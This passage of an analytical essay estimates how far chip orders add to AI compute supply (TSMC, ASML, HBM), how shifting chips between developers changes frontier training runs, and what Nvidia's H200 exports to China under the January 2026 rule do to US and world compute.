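Even a firm commitment often comes too late to add capacity in the year the buyer wants it. Dylan Patel says Nvidia won the largest share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers partly because it placed non-cancellable orders before Google or Amazon did. But TSMC had decided years earlier how many factories would be running in 2026, so Nvidia's commitment mostly determined who got the wafers. To bring about a new factory, a buyer has to commit before the manufacturer decides to build. CNAS reports that customers have already booked all of TSMC's planned fourth factory in Arizona, although construction has not begun. Their bookings may have helped persuade TSMC to build it. To add capacity, a buyer who commits now would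 have to persuade TSMC to build another factory after that one.

### Would competition raise investment?

Thompson argues that TSMC's caution makes sense for TSMC but passes the risk to its customers. TSMC bears the loss if it builds too much, but if it builds too little, cloud companies lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. Begging TSMC to build more does not help, because the company has already declined to take the risk of overbuilding.

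In his view, only the fear of losing business to Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest much more, and the rival's own factories would add to total capacity. But customers hesitate to switch because getting a chip to work on another company's process takes years, and the result may be worse. Samsung and Intel therefore lack the orders that would make them serious competitors.

TSMC's behaviour since January partly supports him. In October, Wei said he did not want to leave business opportunities to others, so he seems to be thinking about competition. But TSMC has raised its investment sharply while still making nearly all the most advanced chips, so stronger demand may be enough to explain the increase.

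The memory industry is harder to reconcile with Thompson's argument, because its three competing makers still cut their investment in 2023 and 2024. Another possible remedy is for customers to take on part of the risk, as Micron's have done by agreeing to pay whether or not they need the memory. Cloud companies could offer TSMC similar terms, but that would help only if TSMC could get the machines and workers it needed to add capacity.

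### Compute and other commodities

Dwarkesh Patel argues against treating AI chips like metals. When a metal becomes expensive, mining companies dig up more of it and manufacturers switch to other materials. He thinks AI chips have fewer substitutes and that their makers are much less able to meet a sudden rise in demand. He also notes that Ehrlich would have won his bet in some other decades, so the history of metals is weaker evidence for abundance than it first appears.

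Based on his growth estimates, once AI companies have few wafers left to take from other devices, better chip technology and new factories alone would multiply capacity by only about 1.7 a year (1.4 × 1.2), instead of three. To keep capacity tripling, manufacturers would have to more than double their wafer output every year.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the shortage will eventually end, and he expects compute to become cheap once robots can make computers from raw materials. His factor of 1.2 for new factories also depends on decisions that companies can change. TSMC and its toolmakers keep their prices down, so they respond mainly to orders and forecasts. Supply could therefore expand while their prices barely change, which would make the price elasticity a poor way to estimate *a*.

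### Lithography machines

Chipmakers print the finest parts of a circuit with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Dylan Patel estimates that it takes about three and a half of these machines to make enough Nvidia Rubin chips each year for a 1-gigawatt data centre. The chips need about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million passes. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can make about 590,000 passes a year.

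Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay ASML twice as much and raise their total cost by only about 2%. But ASML could not quickly build more machines even with the extra money. Each one needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people do this work.

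In March, he expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 machines a year to 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 by 2030. In July, ASML (2026) said it would expand its 2026 capacity of about 65 machines by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. Together, the two increases would bring capacity to about 110 machines in 2028, two years before he had expected output to pass 100. By October, ASML was saying that its plans for both years would still fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to add more in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

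Even so, the number of machines in use will grow slowly, because ASML adds to a large existing stock. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. On Patel's forecast, they would have about 700 by the end of 2030, an increase of about 21% a year. If ASML instead raised its output by 30% every year until then, chipmakers would have about 860, an increase of 26% a year. The extra 160 machines could make enough chips for about 45 more gigawatts a year if all of them were used to make AI chips.

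Chipmakers can get more out of the machines they have. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, and around the end of the decade a new memory design could need far fewer EUV passes per gigabyte. Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older processes that do not need EUV, but Patel expects those chips to perform much worse.

Dylan Patel expects the main limit on new factories to be a shortage of clean rooms in 2026 and 2027, and a shortage of EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. From then on, a new factory may not add to world supply even if an order clearly caused it to be built. If ASML has sold every machine it can make, TSMC can equip an extra factory only with machines that Samsung, Intel or a memory maker would have received. The factory's AI chips are additional only if those machines would otherwise have made something else, such as phone processors. The same problem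 weakens Thompson's proposal, because a stronger Intel or Samsung would need machines from ASML too.

### Testing the additive view

AI customers together must have caused much of TSMC's expansion, since it would be spending far less without them. Supporters of the additive view can point to this, but it does not follow that each order caused its own share of the expansion.

Suppose customers want 130 units of capacity in 2028, but TSMC can build only 100 because it lacks workers and machines. If a buyer of 5 units withdraws, the others still want 125 and TSMC still builds 100, so that buyer's *a* is zero. Now suppose TSMC could build 130 units but expects demand of only 100. A firm order for 5 more could lead it to build 105, in which case *a* would be 1.

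The market in late 2026 looks more like the case in which TSMC cannot build fast enough. If the shortage eases towards the end of the decade, manufacturers will worry about demand again, and a firm order will have more influence on how much they build. The strict additive view holds only if the buyer commits early enough and for long enough to change the manufacturer's decision, the manufacturer can get machines that would not have made AI chips elsewhere, and no later glut leads manufacturers to cut investment. Some large prepaid orders for 2030 and beyond may come close to meeting these conditions, but an ordinary order for 2027 does not.

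### Evidence that would identify one buyer's effect

Public figures cannot show what a single order did, because TSMC reports its spending as a total and its AI customers have been raising their forecasts at the same time. The most direct evidence would be TSMC's internal building plans from just before and after a large customer signed a contract, along with the equipment orders that followed. ASML's delivery schedule would show whether another chipmaker had to wait longer for machines.

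Without access to those records, a researcher could look for a change in one company's orders that was unrelated to demand for AI, such as a delay caused by a fault in a chip's design. Dylan Patel says that Google and Amazon had such delays while Nvidia kept asking for more wafers, and that this helped Nvidia get most of the supply. If TSMC gave Google's and Amazon's production slots to Nvidia and did not change its building plans, the lost orders did not reduce capacity, and *a* was close to zero. To confirm this, we would need to know whether TSMC postponed any equipment orders at the time.

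The terms of a prepaid contract would also help with this estimate. If a customer's deposit pays for a building that the manufacturer had shelved, the capacity is probably additional. If the customer signed after construction began, the contract more likely reserves output the manufacturer already planned to produce.

### A range for *a*

The ranges in the table are estimates based on judgement. They apply to a large order placed in late 2026 and count chips made from phone makers' wafers as additional. The last column shows how much a frontier developer's order for 100,000 chips adds to frontier compute if *f* is 0.6.

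| Chips due in | Additional share (*a*) | Gain in frontier compute (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0 to 0.2 | 40,000 to 52,000 |
| Three years | 0.1 to 0.5 | 46,000 to 70,000 |
| Five years | 0.2 to 0.7 | 52,000 to 82,000 |

The order cannot lead to a new factory opening within one year, so manufacturers can supply the extra chips only by running existing machines harder, converting production lines, or using wafers or memory that would have gone into other products.

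Within three years, the order can affect how soon manufacturers fill existing buildings with machines, but any new factory it leads to may not be producing yet. Phone makers will also have fewer wafers left to give up. Five years is long enough to build factories and for ASML to expand. The upper limit stays below 1 because some of the machines would have made AI chips for other customers anyway, and because a later glut could reduce investment.

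Orders that join an existing queue belong near the bottom of each range, and early, prepaid, multi-year commitments nearer the top. The five-year gain also depends on who else is buying by then. If *f* has risen to 0.9, the same order adds only 28,000 to 73,000 chips to frontier compute.

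## What a transfer of chips does to the largest training runs

The gains calculated so far are gains in the total chips held by all frontier developers, but each developer trains its best model on the chips it controls. If chips move from several developers to one, that developer can train a larger model than any of them could before, even though factories have made no extra chips.

### Same total, larger run

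Suppose four developers each have 25 units of compute and put half of it, 12.5 units, into their largest training run. One of them then acquires 5 units from each of the others. It now has 40 units, the others have 20 each, and the total is still 100. If they all still put half into their largest run, the biggest run grows from 12.5 units to 20, which is 60% more.

A transfer from the leader to a follower does the reverse. If the leader gives 10 of its 40 units to a follower with 20, both have 30. The largest run shrinks from 20 units to 15 and the follower's grows from 10 to 15, which closes the gap.

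| Units held by each developer | Total | Biggest run | Smallest of the four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| 40, 18, 18, 18 | 94 | 20 | 9 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20, with the leader's extra 15 units serving customers | 100 | 12.5 | 10 |

In the fourth row, the biggest run can grow while the total falls. This could happen if the leader buys older chips whose memory would otherwise have gone into faster chips for its rivals. In the last row, the leader uses all its new chips to serve customers. Nobody trains a larger model than before, and the three rivals train smaller ones.

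A developer that loses chips can also train for longer. A follower whose run drops from 12.5 units to 10 can perform the same number of operations in 25% more time, so a three-month run takes about three weeks longer. The loss then delays its next model without making it smaller.

Real developers put much less than half of their compute into one run. If OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 ran at a fifth of their rated speed, together they could have performed the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations used to train GPT-6 Astra in about 16 days. The 60% increase in the example holds for any share of compute, as long as that share stays the same.

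Some evidence suggests that the largest runs grow at about the same rate as developers' total compute. Epoch AI notes that the fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's total compute roughly matches the four- to fivefold growth in the compute of frontier training runs, though Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. But a developer that uses only a small part of its chips for its largest run could also enlarge that run by moving chips from experiments or from serving customers, without acquiring more.

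### How developers divide their compute

A developer uses compute to run experiments, train the models it releases, and serve those models to customers. Companies usually report experiments and training together as R&D.

| Developer and period | R&D, including training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most | less than a third |

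Using press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 compute at an estimated $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving. The serving figure is rougher because Epoch AI inferred it from Anthropic's reported profit margin.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to the filing for its planned stock-market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to R&D (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

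Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend more on compute for experiments than for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. Figures Anthropic published for one week in July 2026 show that research carried out by AI systems used about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

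A developer may use new chips to serve customers because customers pay at once, while research brings in money later or not at all. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than $5. That figure is an average, but when a developer is turning customers away, the next chip probably earns a good return too.

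Some chips, such as the mixed generations in Colossus 1, are also unsuitable for large training runs, and others are outside the developer's control. For instance, OpenAI does not decide how Microsoft uses the chips that run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

Chips that serve customers can still help research indirectly. If a developer moves its customers to newly rented chips, it can return the old ones to its researchers. Customers' payments also fund more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's compute costs at 58% of revenue. But when chip factories are running at full capacity, much of this spending buys chips that other users would have had.

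### Usage limits in the spring of 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Its compute spending was about $3 billion that quarter and reportedly doubled in the next, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic did not relax Claude Code's usage limits, including the lower peak-hour limits, until May, when it leased Colossus 1. The lease was meant to provide capacity for consumers and "prosumers", according to Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao (*Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*).

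Anthropic could probably have served these customers sooner by taking chips from research, which was using most of its compute. Instead, it kept the limits until it had found more chips. This suggests that it was protecting its research, and that the lease mainly increased the compute available to customers. If Anthropic had been about to move research chips to customers, the lease would have let research keep them, and some of the gain would have gone to future models.

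A company may limit usage even when chips aren't scarce. Subscribers pay a fixed price, so the company may cap heavy users because they cost more to serve than they pay. This motive explains a constant cap better than one that tightens at peak hours, when many people want the same machines at once. But a shortage at peak hours doesn't mean that chips are short all day, and researchers may be able to use some of the same machines at night.

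### How far chips determine capability

A larger training run does not always produce a better model, because developers also make algorithmic progress by finding model designs, training methods and data that give better results from the same number of operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high.

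Running at a fifth of their rated speed, all of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. The final run for a model trained with that many operations is therefore unlikely to have limited Anthropic. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if developers need most of their chips to work out what to train.

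Some runs may be larger. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a user called Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that the original Fable used three times that number and that newer methods could now produce an equally good model with a third of the compute. A developer could use such an improvement to save chips or to train a better model with the same chips.

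*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so training an equally capable model a year later would take about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI makes this kind of estimate by combining models' scores on many tests with data on their training compute, then calculating how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, software may have improved faster than such estimates imply.

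At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress takes about three months to match a 60% increase in the size of a run. The transfer in the example, from 25 units to 40, therefore gives the leader's next model roughly a three-month advantage. That is small compared with a year of algorithmic progress, but such progress does not cancel it, because the leader can use better algorithms and more chips together.

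Recent data from OpenAI also suggest that something other than the number of chips can change the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen text from OpenAI's own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025.

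OpenAI's budget for compute roughly tripled in 2026, and its data centre capacity had also roughly tripled in each of the previous two years, so faster growth in its total compute probably does not explain the change. OpenAI may have found better methods or put a larger share of its compute into pretraining. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

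### How developers with fewer chips keep up

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers whether developers with so much less compute can make up for it by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or learning from the leaders' models.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best-known example of what they can do. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It guesses that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, took ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative. OpenAI had already shown that such models work, so DeepSeek did not have to discover it.

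Developers can copy new methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a developer that copies a method still has to train a model with it, which may take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their models.

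Epoch AI thinks learning from the leaders' models helps most. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This may cut the compute needed severalfold, though the evidence is patchy and savings vary between tests. Smaller models retain less of the stronger model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Among models trained on R1's answers, one with nearly as many active parameters as R1 scored 62.1%, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored 33.8%. Leaders can also limit distillation by keeping their best models private.

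Epoch AI judges that these methods narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably do not close it. If a leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve sixfold, the two together amount to 24-fold growth a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the compute would be about nine months behind.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models whose weights anyone can download were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Many developers of these open models have far less compute than the leaders, so this lag is consistent with copying and distillation making up for part of the compute gap. However, the finding covers only one field, and the size of the compute gap varies between developers.

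### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

A chip shortage would slow AI progress less if it pushed developers to find better methods. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect this. A developer with few chips has to save compute, so it may try risky ideas that could greatly reduce how much it needs. A leader may prefer proven methods because a failed run costs it many times as much. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text.

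The main objection is that experiments also need compute. Developers often have to test a new method at several sizes to learn whether it still works in a large model. Some methods also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how models improve with size) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips. These companies also had more money to hire researchers, so access to chips may not fully explain their advances.

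A chip shortage may hamper research more as AI systems do more of the work. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. These agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments and customers' requests, so a developer that is short of chips can also run fewer agents to look for ways to use fewer chips.

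A developer that loses chips can offset the loss only if scarcity leads it to make improvements it would not have made anyway. The table shows a developer that loses 5 of its 25 units. Effective compute is the developer's compute multiplied by a year's improvement in efficiency.

| Case | Compute | Efficiency gain in a year | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of chips | 25 | 6-fold | 150 |
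| Loss does not affect research | 20 | 6-fold | 120 |
| Research slows by a fifth | 20 | 4.2-fold | 84 |
| Scarcity fully offsets the loss | 20 | 7.5-fold | 150 |

The third case assumes that the pace of research is proportional to compute. This is probably too pessimistic, since researchers also learn from rivals and can choose their experiments more carefully. To offset the loss fully, a developer with 20% fewer chips would have to make algorithmic progress about 12% faster. That is conceivable if it had been wasting compute. A developer left with a tenth of its compute would need a 60-fold improvement in the year, which means making progress about 2.3 times as fast with a tenth of the chips for experiments. Faster algorithmic progress under scarcity could plausibly offset a small loss of compute, but it is unlikely to offset a tenfold one.

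## Testing a chip export: Nvidia's H200 sales to China

Chinese developers have had fewer chips than their American rivals, partly because since 2022 the United States has restricted what Nvidia can sell them. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced an exception for the H200, a chip Nvidia released in 2024. The exception requires that exports not leave American customers with fewer chips. An exporter therefore has to show who would have had the chips if China had not bought them.

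### The January 2026 rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, used to presume that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and for chips of similar or lower performance. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said in an agency statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

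To qualify, an exporter must certify three things about supply and provide data to support them:

- The exports will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips to use in the United States.
- They will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users.
- China will receive no more than half as much computing power, in any one chip model, as US customers have received in that model.

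Other conditions exclude military users and require an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they go to China.

IFP estimates that the third condition would allow Nvidia to export about 790,000 H200s. The estimate assumes that Nvidia had sold roughly 2.1 million H200s, three quarters of them to the United States. Allowing for errors in those figures, IFP puts the upper limit at about 1 million. Staying under this cap would not show that the exports displaced no American sales, because Nvidia could export far fewer chips and still take every one from an American customer.

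The first two conditions protect American users of phone processors, gaming chips and server processors, as well as users of AI chips. If TSMC makes H200s with capacity that would have made processors for American phones, the H200s count towards *a*, but the export still breaks the second condition. But the two conditions protect an American company's data centre abroad only if it serves users in the United States.

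Members of Congress from both parties had proposed similar protections. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 included a fair-pricing provision, because a low price for Chinese buyers can draw chips away from American buyers even without a shortage. The bill failed late that year. Another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was still before Congress in March 2026. IFP describes both as attempts to establish an "America First" policy for AI computing power.

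### Chips that Nvidia had already made

BIS did not explain how it would decide whether an export takes chips from American customers. In March 2026, Georgia Adamson and Tim Fist of IFP proposed a test that separates chips in stock from chips not yet made. Under their test, an export from stock diverts a chip only if an American customer would have bought it at the price offered to China.

They found only weak public evidence that this would happen. Most customers wanted newer models. Nvidia already held about 700,000 H200s and made about 250,000 more in early 2026, so it may have had as many as 950,000.

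Prices make it less clear whether American companies would have bought the H200s offered to China. Nvidia reportedly offered them to Chinese customers for about $27,000 each, while online prices for American buyers were $30,000 to $34,000. A company paying the online price might have bought more chips at the Chinese price. But large cloud companies negotiate discounts, and some customers could reportedly buy H200s for as little as $17,000 to $19,000, so the Chinese price would not have tempted them. IFP therefore suggests that BIS ask exporters for their current orders, price offers and recent enquiries from American customers.

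IFP counts an export as a diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chips on the same terms. This test fits the rule, which forbids any delay to American orders, but it does not measure how many chips American customers lose. Suppose Nvidia exports 100,000 H200s from stock, and American companies would have bought 5,000 of them at the Chinese price. The export fails the test, but nobody else would have bought the other 95,000, so *a* is 0.95.

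Exporting chips from old stock still uses factory capacity if Nvidia makes new ones to replace them. Nvidia kept making H200s in 2026 despite its large stock. IFP infers that Nvidia either had fewer left than publicly available figures suggest or wanted to keep some in the United States.

### Chips made to order

Producing new H200s diverts capacity from American customers if the H200 shares an input with chips those customers want, the input is scarce, and the factory would otherwise have used it for those customers. IFP judges that new H200s almost certainly met all three conditions in 2026.

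The H200, Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPUv7 all use the same eight-layer stacks of HBM3e memory, so a stack that goes into an H200 is unavailable for the other two. Nvidia can move these stacks between its own chips without asking a supplier to change anything.

Other chips, such as Nvidia's new Vera Rubin, share only production equipment with the H200. Rubin chips use HBM4, which cannot replace the H200's HBM3e, but SK Hynix and Micron make the silicon for both types of memory on the same production lines. Competition for these lines takes longer to affect output because suppliers plan production well in advance. A short run of H200s may therefore displace B200s but few Rubins, while years of H200 production could displace both.

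**Scarce inputs.** Logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging were all in short supply, though the evidence is weakest for packaging. The American company Amkor reportedly packages most of the H200s for China, which reduces the load on TSMC's packaging lines, but Amkor's capacity is unknown.

**Who would otherwise get the chips.** About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American cloud companies had long backlogs of orders for newer Nvidia chips. The backlogs are better evidence than the US share of compute, because they show that American customers were waiting for chips that needed the same inputs as the H200.

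If Nvidia made the H200s within its own TSMC allocation, a company such as xAI, which relied almost entirely on Nvidia, would have had few alternatives.

### How much computing power an H200 costs

The earlier figure of 1.7 units of computing power lost for each unit exported comes from IFP's comparison of the H200 with the B200. At six stacks each, 100,000 H200s use 600,000 stacks of HBM3e, enough for 75,000 B200s at eight stacks each. A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1,979 trillion for an H200:

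(75,000 × 4,500) / (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7

IFP calls its estimates maximum trade-offs because they assume that memory makers cannot produce any extra stacks. The table relaxes that assumption. The last row assumes that HBM is plentiful and logic wafers limit production. A B200 has two large dies and an H200 has one of about the same size, so in that case two H200s displace one B200.

| Assumption | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Computing power lost per unit exported |
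|---|---|---|
| HBM supply is fixed | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| Memory makers produce a fifth of the stacks as extra output | 60,000 | 1.4 |
| Memory makers produce two fifths as extra output | 45,000 | 1.0 |
| Logic wafers are fixed and HBM is plentiful | 50,000 | 1.1 |

Other customers lose more computing power than China gains unless extra HBM production covers about 41% of the memory used in the exported H200s. That much extra production was unlikely in 2026, when memory makers had sold out their HBM for the year. The loss could be larger if the H200s displaced chips other than the B200. IFP estimates that it would be nearly 2 times the exported computing power if they displaced AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and nearly 2.6 times if they displaced Microsoft's Maia 200. These comparisons are rougher because the companies measure performance in different number formats.

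If H200s displaced B200s at the maximum rate, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 left other customers with about 190,000 fewer B200s. Those B200s would have supplied about 430,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, one and a half times as much as Colossus 1.

### Nvidia's switch to Vera Rubin

In early March 2026, Nvidia stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. A few weeks later, Huang said that Nvidia had secured Chinese approvals and was restarting H200 production.

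The halt is useful evidence because a regulatory delay caused it, not a change in demand for AI. When the Chinese orders stalled, Nvidia used its production slots for AI chips that American companies had ordered, rather than leaving them empty or giving them up to phone makers. This shows that the H200s and those chips competed for at least some of the same capacity, and suggests that *a* was close to zero for the H200s that Nvidia would have made in those slots.

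The switch does not confirm the figure of 1.7. Vera Rubin uses a different TSMC process and type of memory from the H200, and the reports do not give the number of Rubins Nvidia gained. The switch also lasted only weeks, and the accounts of it come from unnamed sources. It is also not evidence about the H200s already in Nvidia's warehouse, which American customers may not have wanted.

### Does every exported chip cost an American company one?

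When an H200 exported to China comes from unsold stock, American companies may lose no chips. When it is newly made, they may lose only three quarters of a chip, but that chip would be much faster than the H200. CNAS therefore oversimplifies when it claims that every chip exported to China, including older chips such as the H200, means one fewer for American companies.

Nvidia must formally take the opposite position because of what the January rule requires exporters to certify. Its large stock of unsold H200s supports that certification for chips it had already made.

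Huang's remarks make the claim harder to believe for newly made H200s. In January he said Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain" to make H200s, and in March he said of its newer chips that "we are going to be short". CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify new production, because all AI chips draw on the same factories. An exporter also cannot know how TSMC would otherwise have used the capacity, so BIS would have to ask TSMC.

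CNAS's second argument does not depend on how many chips Americans lose. Even if a Chinese buyer uses its H200s for harmless purposes, the purchase may free other chips in China for the military or surveillance. The rule's checks on end users cannot prevent this, because they cover only the exported chips, not the chips freed up.

CNAS objects to some exports but favours selling chips to allies, because most of these sales supply data centres that American companies are building abroad. If F in the formula for ΔF is American companies' compute, chips in those data centres still count towards it.

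### Would refusing to sell help Huawei?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips gives Chinese companies a larger market and a stronger reason to invest in their own. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also sells phones and network equipment in much of the world. If its AI chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers who already use its other products might choose them too. Brookings therefore recommends selling China capable chips but not the best ones. It made this argument about the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip, four months before Trump approved the H200.

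The case against this view rests on how few AI chips Huawei can make. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, Chris McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and estimated their production. His lower estimates for Huawei match the high end of public forecasts, and his higher ones double them.

| Year | Huawei's AI chips, lower estimate | Huawei's AI chips, higher estimate | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, higher estimate |
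|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia is improving its chips much faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from about five times in 2025. According to Huawei's own plans, its new 2026 chips would be less powerful than its best 2025 chip.

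More investment may not raise Huawei's output quickly. US controls bar Chinese designers from using TSMC, so they depend on Chinese factories that cannot buy the most advanced equipment. High-bandwidth memory is scarce too. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but, because of this shortage, finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to researchers at DeepSeek. Huawei would need about 1.7 million of them to replace 1 million H200s. To make up for 1 million refused H200 exports in 2026, it would have had to produce nearly three times as many chips as in McGuire's lower estimate.

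These figures are a stronger reply to Brookings for the next few years than for the next decade. Huawei also does not have to match Nvidia's total output to supply a Chinese frontier developer. Even at 60% of an H100's performance, 1 million Ascend chips would match the computing power of 600,000 H100s, about what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

Events in 2026 did not fit Brookings's argument well. Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. By August, Chinese chips were taking over the domestic market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If Beijing will promote its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, US export policy has less influence on Huawei's investment than Brookings suggests.

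Beijing's decision also counts against part of McGuire's account. He thought China had refused the H20 mainly as a tactic to obtain better chips, but it then restricted the better H200 too.

### The American share and the world's frontier compute

An export can reduce the American share of AI compute while increasing the world's frontier compute. Suppose the world runs 20 million H100e, three quarters of it in the United States, and Nvidia then exports 1 million H200s to China, about the most the January rule would allow. Assume that any chips displaced by the export would have gone to American users, and that both countries use 60% of their chips for frontier work.

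| Source and use of the exported chips | US compute (H100e) | World compute (H100e) | US share | Change in world frontier compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export | 15 million | 20 million | 75% | |
| Stock that nobody else wanted | 15 million | 21 million | 71% | +600,000 |
| Stock that American customers would have bought | 14 million | 20 million | 70% | 0 |
| New production with fixed HBM | 13.3 million | 19.3 million | 69% | −420,000 |
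| New production that China stores and does not use | 13.3 million | 18.3 million | 73% | −1.02 million |

The American share falls in every case, but world frontier compute may rise, fall or stay the same. Selling unwanted stock takes no chips from American companies and brings idle hardware into use in China. Making new H200s for China leaves both the United States and the world with less computing power. A government that wants to preserve the American lead has reason to oppose both kinds of export. Someone who wants to slow frontier AI everywhere would oppose selling the stock but might welcome the new production.

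The result for new production depends on who uses the chips. If Chinese buyers used all of them for frontier work and only 40% of the displaced chips would have gone to American frontier developers, world frontier compute would rise by 320,000 H100e. But the buyers that Washington approved include Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and these companies also need chips for online shopping, advertising and video recommendations.

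### What reached China by December 2026

Far fewer chips reached mainland China than either side of the debate had expected. McGuire had considered exports of 3 million H200s in 2026, which would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but that deliveries were still negligible. As of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

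Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says they had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

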